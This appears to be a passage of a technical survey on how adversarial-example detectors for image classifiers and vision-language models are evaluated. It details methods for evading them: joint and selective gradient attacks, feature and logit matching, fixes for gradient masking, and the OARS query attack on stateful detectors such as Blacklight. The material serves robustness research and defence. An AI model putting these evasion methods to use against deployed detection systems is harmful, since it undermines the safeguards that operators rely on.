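- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), which runs a second copy of the classifier on a transformed version of the image and flags inputs on which the two disagree too much. Its developers assume that adversarial examples lie near sharply curved decision boundaries, where a slight shift of the boundary changes the label.
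- A detector that borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It uses statistics called SPAM features, which describe how the differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another.

Every attack had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label and also evade a detector whose threshold flags 5% of clean images. An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

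| Detector | Images | Success rate reported by developers | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Better of the two, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 37% | 100% |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | – | 98.8% | 100% |

None of the four detectors offers real protection at the common perturbation budget of 8/255. Bryniarski and colleagues sent their adversarial examples to the developers of Honeypot and DLA, who confirmed the results, so the results for those two detectors can't be due to faulty copies.

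The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues didn't break the complete published system. They replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network and left out a second, more complex set of features that the developers had proposed. They also had to write a smooth approximation of the SPAM features, which count how often certain pixel differences occur, because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Their attack makes it hard to believe that SPAM features alone can reveal adversarial examples.

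Selective steps sometimes work better than orthogonal ones. On DLA at the small budget, they succeeded more than twice as often. But when Bryniarski and colleagues tightened the Honeypot detector until it flagged half of all clean images, orthogonal steps still succeeded 93% of the time at ε = 0.01, against 51% for selective steps. An evaluator should therefore run both. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their attack blindly to future detectors, which may need a different way of avoiding waste.

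They compared their success rates with those the developers had reported, not with those of an attack on a weighted sum with a carefully tuned λ. The experiments show that the developers had greatly underestimated the attacker in all four evaluations, but not how much of the difference comes from avoiding waste and how much from simply attacking the detector with more care.

### GeoDetect

Developers of three detectors from 2026 tested them with joint attacks. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed *GeoDetect* to protect vision-language models, which turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, with matching images and captions placed close together. They argue that attacks push an image's embedding away from the region where clean embeddings lie. GeoDetect measures this with one of several scores, such as the average distance to the ten nearest embeddings in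 a batch of clean images (k-NN), or local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which an earlier detector for image classifiers also used.

The joint attack maximises

main loss − 0.1 × GeoDetect's score

with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attacker knows the model, the type of score and how the developers set the threshold, but computes the score against a different batch of clean images from the one the detector uses. This is close to perfect knowledge. The table shows the AUC for attacks on images alone, in a task that matches images to captions. Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs, and the four models are two versions of CLIP, plus ALBEF and TCL.

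| Model | Images | k-NN, detector ignored | k-NN, joint attack | LID, detector ignored | LID, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | COCO | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | COCO | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| ALBEF | Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
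| ALBEF | COCO | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TCL | Flickr30k | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| TCL | COCO | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The k-NN figures don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust and reliably tells adversarial images from clean ones across all models. An AUC of 0.51 is about as good as guessing, and 0.74 is far too low for a system that has to keep false alarms rare. With LID and the ViT version of CLIP, the AUC of 0.32 means the detector mostly scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

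The better LID figures may be partly due to a weak attack. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined image-and-text embedding, taking LID into account made the images easier to detect, raising the AUC on Flickr30k from 0.74 to 0.90. A well-built joint attack shouldn't do worse than one that ignores the detector. The joint attacks on ALBEF and TCL were also run under different conditions, with batches of 32 images instead of 64 and half as many neighbours for LID. The LID detector feeds scores from several layers into a logistic regression, while the attack formula subtracts the score of an embedding. Attacking the regression's final output would be more direct.

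Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran selective gradient descent and again describe GeoDetect as robust. Since they also use "robust" for AUCs between 0.50 and 0.74, that description is weak evidence. Their joint attack used only one weight, 0.1, yet it defeated or nearly defeated the k-NN version on half of the combinations in the table. The attack was too weak a test to show that the LID version is safe.

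### GraphRectify

*GraphRectify* transfers a detector from one network to another, and its final evaluation uses joint attacks throughout. With r(x′) for the detector's logit, the attacker maximises

ℓ(x′, y) − log(1 + exp(r(x′)))

The second part is large when the detector is confident that the image is adversarial and close to zero when it is confident that the image is clean. Both parts have a weight of 1 in every experiment, and the L∞ budget is 8/255. Averaged over three datasets and all the transfers between networks, the results were:

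| Joint attack | Gradient steps | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini–Wagner style, with an L∞ budget | 40 | 0.885 |
| PGD with momentum and shrinking steps | 100 | 0.912 |

The attack with the most steps was the easiest to detect, and the one-step attack was the hardest. If the objective suited the attacker's goal, more steps should have helped.

A likely cause is that the attacks wasted perturbation on a classifier they had already fooled. When r falls well below zero, the detector's part of the objective is nearly flat, so lowering r further gains almost nothing. The cross-entropy loss can rise without limit, so an attack with many steps keeps raising it long after the label is wrong, even if this makes the image more suspicious. The classifier's accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 9% under attack, which fits this account. The attacks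 therefore had plenty of room to fool the classifier less often in exchange for evading the detector more often. Selective steps, or just a few other weights, would have tested whether they could do so.

Another part of the design may have weakened the attacks. GraphRectify runs each image through both the old network and the new one, and uses the old network's activations to correct the new one's. It detaches these reference activations, so no gradient flows back through the old network. That makes sense during training, but an attack that used the same code would miss one of the ways the image affects the detector's score.

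The evaluation covers 2,700 combinations of dataset, network, amount of data, detector variant, attack and random seed. It gives a fair comparison between ways of transferring a detector, which is its main purpose. It is a weak test of security, however, because every combination uses the same two weights. The AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 is best read as an upper limit on what the detector would achieve against a more careful attacker.

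### USAD

*USAD* tests batches of images, so an attacker has to make the whole batch look ordinary. It combines two statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the classifier's features spread within the batch and within a clean reference set. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) adds random noise to each image several times and compares how the features respond. The joint attack is a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss while lowering the statistic under test, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of adversarial batches detected, at a false alarm rate of 5%:

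| Statistic | Detector ignored, 10 images | Joint attack, 10 images | Joint attack, 20 images | Joint attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| PCD alone | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| USAD, both combined | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

Testing a detector only with attacks that ignore it can be very misleading. VD performed perfectly against ordinary PGD, but it detected fewer than one batch in five when the attack took VD into account.

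The combined test withstood attack much better than either VD or PCD alone. One explanation is that the changes that help an image evade VD make it easier for PCD to detect, so an attacker can't evade both at once. Another is that the combined statistic may be harder to lower by gradient descent, in which case a better objective would reduce the 82%. Running the images made against VD alone and those made against PCD alone through the combined test would help distinguish between these explanations.

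An attacker who knows that the detector works on batches can also mix adversarial images with clean ones, which requires no gradient. Against ordinary PGD with batches of 50, USAD's detection rate fell from 100% to 90% when 60% of the images were clean, and to 35% when 80% were clean. At 80%, each batch carries ten adversarial images to the classifier, and about two batches in three raise no alarm, even though the attacker has not disguised the images. A fully informed attacker would both dilute the batch and lower the statistic, and would probably do considerably better than either figure suggests.

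## When an attack fails for the wrong reason

When a joint attack fails, either no image within the budget fools both the classifier and the detector, or such images exist and the search failed to find them. Both can produce the same detection rate, so USAD's 82% could have either cause. Researchers have found several ways to tell the two apart, mostly by re-examining defences that had seemed strong.

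### Gradient masking

A defence causes gradient masking if its gradients are useless to an attack even though the model isn't robust. This can happen by accident, for example when training on one-step attacks curves the loss sharply around each training image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner study defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and distinguish three kinds.

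Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step of the defence changes its output in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with ten digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the digits unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 flips one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Numerical errors, such as a number too small for the computer to represent, can also shatter gradients.

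The remedy is to keep the real step when running the image through the network, but to use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the stand-in replaces each jump with a ramp. Many defences instead clean up the image with some function t before classifying it. Since t(x) is close to x, the attacker can pretend that t does nothing:

∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at t(x)

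These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. If the attacker uses the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes, they are attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that this worked far less well or not at all.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices. A gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over n draws, r₁ to rₙ:

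∇ₓ E[fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible", but averaging worked.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that repeat a computation many times. A gradient multiplied by 0.9 in each of 100 rounds shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and one multiplied by 1.1 each round grows almost 14,000-fold. An attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by searching over z instead of the image x, where x = h(z) and h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged. Replacing the whole loop with an approximation can also work.

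| Kind of masking | Defence | Remedy | Accuracy reported by developers | Accuracy after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding | Smooth stand-in | 50% | 0% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding | Averaging | 33% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend, which moves each image to a more probable one nearby | Stand-in for the loop | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masking. The researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly; it still classified 55% of attacked MNIST images correctly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

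Masking can also weaken a defence that would otherwise work. The thermometer encoding paper combined its method with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The better attack cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The network had trained on an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

### A detector whose gradient exists but misleads

One of the seven was the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which calculates its score from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image's activations and those of its k nearest neighbours:

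LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

The score is about 1.4 if the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 19 if they lie at 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The developers built an attack that tried to lower this score by gradient descent, but it almost never succeeded.

The formula's gradient treats an image's current neighbours as fixed, but they can change as the image changes. This problem is easy to miss because the formula does have a gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack produced images that either didn't fool the classifier or didn't evade the detector.

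Yet the high-confidence examples that they made without regard to LID cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% with an L∞ budget of 0.015, about half the usual one, and the detector passed 97% of them as clean. It passed 98% of untouched images. (The developers told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't meant LID as a defence, though their paper had argued that it was hard to evade.)

When a joint attack does worse than one that ignores the detector, as here, the result shows a weakness in the attack and can't be used to judge the detector.

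### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five other results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, as in the evaluation of Sabre. The later steps must be leading the search astray.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker with full access could run the black-box attack too. When thermometer encoding's developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, adversarial examples made on a different network had already cut it to 67%.
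- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with an ordinary picture of a dog, which the classifier would label "dog" and the detector would normally pass.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Even 100,000 random points cover almost none of the space within the budget. If some of them fool the model, adversarial examples must be common, and a working gradient attack should find them.
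- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. It allows every change that the smaller one allowed, and many more.

At a large enough budget, an evaluator can calculate the highest accuracy any defence could achieve. With ε = 0.5 in L∞, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can't be right more than about 10% of the time. The developers of one defence, an ensemble of networks, reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. They took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* traces the attack's failure to numerically unstable logarithms in their code. Removing these, and attacking with a better loss and several restarts, cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

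The same paper describes a detector for speech recognition that transcribes the first part of a recording and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the added noise. A careful version of nearly the same attack evaded the detector every time. The median change it needed was 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 to fool the recognizer without the detector.

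### Thirteen defences, all circumvented

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, examines whether evaluations had improved by 2020. Developers were trying harder. By then, nearly all new defences had faced an adaptive attack from their own developers, compared with a third of those in the 2018 re-evaluation and almost none in the 2017 one.

The four researchers picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen aren't a random sample, but they reported the results for all of them. The developers of twelve accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. Five of the defences, including asymmetrical adversarial training, include some form of detection.

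None of this required new techniques. Sometimes the developers had stopped their attacks too early. One ensemble had kept 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01 against attacks of ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of steps cut it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250. Running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%, and repeating a different algorithm a few times eliminated the remaining accuracy.

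More steps don't help if the attack optimizes the wrong objective. The paper calls a loss consistent if improving it always makes the attack stronger. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that fails as an attack.

For detectors, the paper often replaces the usual loss with feature matching. The attacker picks a clean image xₜ from another class and looks for a small change that gives the original image the same inner activations:

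minimise ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²

Here Φ(x) stands for the activations at some layer. If two inputs have closely matching activations, everything the system computes from them will match too, including the label and any suspicion score. One of the thirteen defences combined a complicated classifier with a detector of unusual class probabilities. Trying to lower the detector's score directly was slow and didn't work, but feature matching succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

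*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still cites the re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020, and concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### The Odds are Odd

One of the thirteen showed none of the obvious warning signs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, propose a detector that adds random noise δ to an image and watches the logits. If y is the predicted class and i is any other, the lead of y over i is

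M(x) = Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ᵢ

and the detector measures how far this lead falls, on average, when noise is added:

T(x) = M(x) − E[M(x + δ)]

It flags the image if the fall exceeds a threshold for any class i. (The full version first rescales T using its typical values on clean images.) The reasoning is that an adversarial example is surrounded by images that the classifier labels correctly, so noise tends to push it back towards its true class.

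On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step, following Carlini and Wagner's advice for attacking the dropout detector. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attack images and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean ones. Following the gradient of the test itself had worked less well for the attacker. Roth and colleagues concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence couldn't evade it.

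Some invented figures show what went wrong. Suppose that the detector flags any fall greater than 3:

| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| PGD, averaged over noise | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| What the attacker needs | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The Carlini–Wagner image barely crosses the boundary, so noise easily pushes it back. PGD keeps raising the wrong label's lead, so noise can then reduce that lead by a large amount. Averaging over noise makes the wrong label more stable but doesn't stop PGD from making the lead abnormally large. The attack that had beaten the dropout detector made the label as stable as possible, but evading this detector required matching the stability and confidence of a normal image.

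*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* therefore uses matching again, but on the logits. The attack picks a clean image xₜ of another class and minimises ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖², within the same budget of 8/255. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A version of the detector that needs more computation, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of classifier runs per image, caught 10%. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over noise, the detector caught none.

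Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently broke the detector in *Are Odds Really Odd?*. Their attack copies the average logits of clean images in the target class, both with and without noise. At one noise level, with a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 99.9% of images from a standard attack and 48.8% from the noise-averaged attack, but only 2.2% from theirs. At the other three noise levels, it caught less than 1% of theirs.

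Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector by training a small network to recognise the copied logits. The network caught 62.7% of these images, but only 1.7% once the attack targeted the network too. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, it caught only 2.9%. They conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from one small detector design and one ordinary classifier. Copying the logits of another class is much harder if the classifier has had adversarial training, and neither re-evaluation tested the detector on such a classifier.

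### Planting an adversarial example

Warning signs appear only if an evaluator happens to run the right comparison. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly, by giving it a problem that they know has a solution:

1. Take a clean image and draw 999 random points within the budget, plus one point at a corner, where every value has moved by the full ε.
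2. Run all of them through the defended classifier and record the activations just before its final layer.
3. Train a new final layer with two classes, which puts the clean image and the 999 points in one class and the corner point in the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the developers' own attack on the modified network.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak to support any claim about the original defence. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. A random search with about as many tries shows how hard the problem is. If random search also succeeds, the problem is too easy for a pass to be good evidence that the attack is strong.

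Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. On one defence that nobody had yet broken, the developers' attack scored 0.04. Their code let part of the classifier keep changing during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 gave the attack a perfect score and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

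A system with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted point is one the detector does not flag, and the attack must find an input that changes the label without being flagged. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version if the detector flags hardly anything in the artificial problem. The inverted version therefore plants a point that the detector flags, and the attack must find an input that changes the label and is flagged. An attack has to take the detector into account to pass both versions.

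Three of the thirteen defences were detectors: *The Odds are Odd*, the Honeypot detector and ML-LOO. The original evaluations of all three failed. ML-LOO examines how much each part of the input contributes to the classifier's answer. Its developers had attacked only the classifier, and their attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues added feature matching, which raised the score to 0.99. The system's robust accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12%.

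The test makes mistakes in both directions. It passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the developers had aimed an otherwise sound attack away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. The planted problem contains no such errors, so the test can't expose this mistake. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. Four attacks that had already broken the defences they targeted scored below 0.95, including the one that Bryniarski and colleagues used on Honeypot. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but an attack that succeeds doesn't need to pass the test.

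### Checking the search for faults

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for faults in the search itself. They define six indicators, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | Sign of trouble | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the calculation fails | Use a smooth stand-in |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very close to the image | Average over noise |
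| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring 1% or more of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the model the attack used, but not the full system | Include every part of the defence in the loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

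Silent success was widespread. The standard PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image, even if an earlier one had worked. For detectors, checking for transfer failure is especially useful because it shows when an evaluator has attacked only the classifier.

Two of the defences they re-examined were detectors. Deep Neural Rejection adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier. The original attack stopped too early and sometimes got stuck in that class. An attack with more steps and a loss that avoids the class cut robust accuracy on 100 test images from 75% to 3%. The other defence, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, combines several detectors, and they tested one of them. That detector's gradients were so small that the original attack hardly moved. Giving every step a fixed length and doubling the number of steps to 100 cut robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

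Such checks are still needed with an automatic attack. Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, on the same detector. Robust accuracy was 3% with the cross-entropy loss but 68% with another standard loss. An evaluator who had tried only the second loss would have thought the detector fairly strong.

The indicators can't certify a defence, because a different attack might do better even when none of them is triggered. A triggered indicator can also be hard to interpret. Unconstrained failure appeared in tests of six published robust classifiers, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack that fails far from the original image may still search effectively within 8/255 of it, so the reported accuracies could be about right.

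Developers of newer detectors have followed some of this advice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite gradient masking and the failure indicators as reasons to attack a detector's own score, and they attacked the scores of their detector and four simpler ones. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of three L∞ attacks on their detector were within half a percentage point of each other. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three attacks follow gradients through the same two networks and could fail for the same reason. The two planted-example tests would be better checks, as would an attack that works differently, such as one that starts from a heavily altered image and moves back towards the original.

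## Attackers who lack the detector's parameters

An attacker who doesn't have the detector's parameters can't compute its gradients, but can train a copy of the detector, attack the copy with full access, and hope that the result also works on the original. The attacker can also send altered images to the real system and learn from its outputs.

### Training a substitute

Carlini and Wagner tested the first approach on MNIST with their limited-knowledge attacker. For Grosse's detector, which adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, they proceeded as follows:

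1. Split the training images into two halves.
2. Train a protected network on each half, using the same method. One network belongs to the attacker and the other to the defender.
3. Run the Carlini–Wagner attack on the attacker's network for every test image, with full access to its parameters.
4. Submit the resulting images to the defender's network and count how many fool it.

They did the same with two unprotected networks for comparison. The attack succeeded 98% of the time in both cases, and the average L2 distortion was 5.1 without the detector and 5.3 with it.

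With full access, the same attack had needed distortions of 2.05 and 2.26. Without the parameters, the attacker therefore made changes more than twice as large, and people begin to notice changes on MNIST at about 3.8. But nearly all of this protection comes from hiding the classifier, and the detector adds only 4%.

The other detectors gave similar results:

| Detector | First attempt | With larger changes |
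|---|---|---|
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | 84% | 98%, with 28% more distortion |
| Dropout (Feinman) | 90% | 98%, with 15% more distortion |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | Works as well as with full access | – |

(The Metzen figures are for MNIST, although Carlini and Wagner's other tests of that detector used CIFAR-10.)

Against dropout, the full-access attack already looks for an image that fools many random versions of the network, and a separately trained network is much like one more version. The extra 15% brought the distortion to 4.23. Carlini and Wagner count this small gap in dropout's favour, because knowing the detector's parameters makes the attack only slightly easier.

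Against the kernel density detector, the attacker had 5% of the training data, about 3,000 images, and the defender had the rest. That was enough because even the attack with full access had estimated the density from 100 training images.

Keeping these detectors' parameters secret therefore achieves little if the attacker knows the design and can get similar data. The experiments provide less evidence about keeping the design secret, because the attacker's copy always used the defender's architecture and training method, and its data came from the same collection. MNIST is also an easy case. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) note in *Blacklight* that substitute models work much less well for targeted attacks and larger models.

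### Attacks that only send queries

Some systems return a probability for every class. Attacks that use these probabilities are called score-based, while label-only attacks use only the predicted label.

A well-known score-based attack, NES, estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image n times and seeing how the loss responds:

∇ₓℓ(x, y) ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ ℓ(x + σuᵢ, y)·uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random noise pattern, and σ sets its strength. If the loss tends to be higher when the noise brightens a pixel, the estimated gradient for that pixel is positive. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step.

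NES also has a version for attackers who see only the predicted label. For each noisy image, the attacker sends 50 slightly different copies and uses the share classified as the target label as a substitute for that label's probability. With four noisy images per gradient, each step takes 200 queries.

Other label-only attacks start from a picture that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original. The Boundary attack takes small random steps along the border between the two classes. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) finds the border by binary search, then estimates a direction from the labels of nearby points.

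All of these attacks send many similar images, because the noise must be weak for the estimate to describe the loss near x, the steps are short, and a binary search ends with almost identical images. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary images.

The number of queries is part of the attacker's capability, so a test has to set a limit. Li and colleagues allowed 100,000 per image. On unprotected CIFAR-10 classifiers, HSJA always succeeded and needed 1,205 queries on average. Label-only NES succeeded on only 20% of ImageNet images within the limit, even without a detector. Evaluators testing a detector under the same limit could easily credit it with failures that the limit caused, so they also need to report the attack's success rate without the detector.

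### Detectors that remember queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for the run of similar queries instead of judging each image alone. Its detector keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated or brightened copy of it. If a new query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in the history, the system bans the account. The threshold would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone submitted them all in random order.

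A banned attacker can open another account and carry on, so Chen and colleagues measure security by the number of detections before the attack succeeds. The Boundary attack and label-only NES both succeeded every time. The Boundary attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while label-only NES took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both were detected once every 51 queries, which is the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 neighbours.

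They also tested attackers who disguise their queries, which they call query blinding. The attacker transforms each image before sending it, for example by changing its brightness, hoping to give the detector a different picture without changing the classifier's answer. The best transformation used a neural network trained to produce widely differing versions of an image that keep its label. With it, NES succeeded 76% of the time and was detected 97 times on average.

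Li and colleagues consider this inadequate because accounts are cheap. In their example, an attacker who switched accounts after every ban got answers to 322 of 328 queries. Their own detector, Blacklight, compares each query with earlier ones from all users. On CIFAR-10 it works like this:

1. Add a secret random pattern to the image and round the pixel values to steps of 50, so that most small changes disappear.
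2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image and compute a hash, a short scrambled code, for each of the 3,053 positions.
3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if more than 25 of these match the fingerprint of an earlier query.

Blacklight detected every run of the eight attacks tested against it, usually in fewer than ten queries. When it rejected the queries it detected, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. In later tests, query blinding didn't help much against it.

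An earlier version of the paper, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), includes a harder test, which simulates attackers who know the exact gradient at each query and so don't need to send noisy copies. Blacklight caught all those that imitated the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 81% of those that imitated PGD. Its success thus depends partly on how many extra queries existing attacks send.

### OARS

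Each time Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. Chen and colleagues' detector reveals the same kind of information, but the attacker loses an account each time instead of a single query.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, exploited this leak with Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which modifies an existing query attack. To estimate a gradient, the attacker first sends about 20 noisy copies of the image and counts the rejections. If too many are rejected, the attacker makes the noise stronger. Otherwise, the attacker makes it weaker. Ten rounds of this binary search find roughly the weakest noise that gets past the detector. The attacker then estimates the gradient with noise of that strength, replacing any query that the system rejects. OARS chooses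 step sizes in a similar way and stops the search for the class border before the queries get too close together.

An attacker using OARS doesn't need to know which detector is running, or even whether there is one. OARS can evade Blacklight without reversing its hashes, although Li and colleagues had argued that Blacklight is hard to evade because nobody can reverse them.

The table shows the results against Blacklight for six attacks, each tried on 100 images. QEBA is a variant of HSJA, while Square and SurFree search randomly instead of estimating gradients. Figures in brackets are the average number of queries per successful attack. Without OARS, none of the six attacks succeeded on either dataset.

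| Attack with OARS | Uses | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HSJA | Labels | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Labels | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Labels | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Labels | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The final images all stayed within a budget of 0.05, measured as L∞ distance for NES and Square and as the root-mean-square change per pixel value for the other attacks. Blacklight stopped some attacks on ImageNet about half the time, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Blacklight also made attacks somewhat slower. NES needs about 900 queries on an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 1,500 on one protected by Blacklight.

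Feng and colleagues tested a stricter version of Blacklight. Its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they added a second detector, PIHA, attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. They also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels instead of rejecting them, but the system may then mislabel a photograph that someone sends twice, which gives the attacker an error without any change to the image.

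Other detectors probably share Blacklight's trouble with strictness. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on detection rates for a general class of these detectors and show how these rates trade off against false positives. Developers of newer detectors, such as *AdvQDet* (2024), accept that OARS defeated the earlier ones.

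### A detector from June 2026

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) first address false alarms in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Blacklight wrongly flagged at least 96 of 100 sequences of nearly identical security-camera frames. Their detector therefore works in two phases. The first looks for similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but with coarser, partly random rounding (in steps of 80). The second follows the classifier's probability for one label through each group of similar queries. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. The detector raises an alarm if a statistical test finds such a pattern.

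The detector flagged none of the camera sequences and all 100 of the attack sequences on each dataset. On average, it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The main test included only the first 50 queries of each attack, so the ImageNet average could not have been much higher.

Most attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries, so an alarm after 45 queries usually comes in time. But the second phase needs at least 15 similar queries, and some attacks finish with fewer. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary Square attack beat PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, with an average of three queries.

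Lee and colleagues also tested the first phase against OARS. They used the HSJA and Boundary attacks on 20 images from each dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries. Neither attack ever succeeded.

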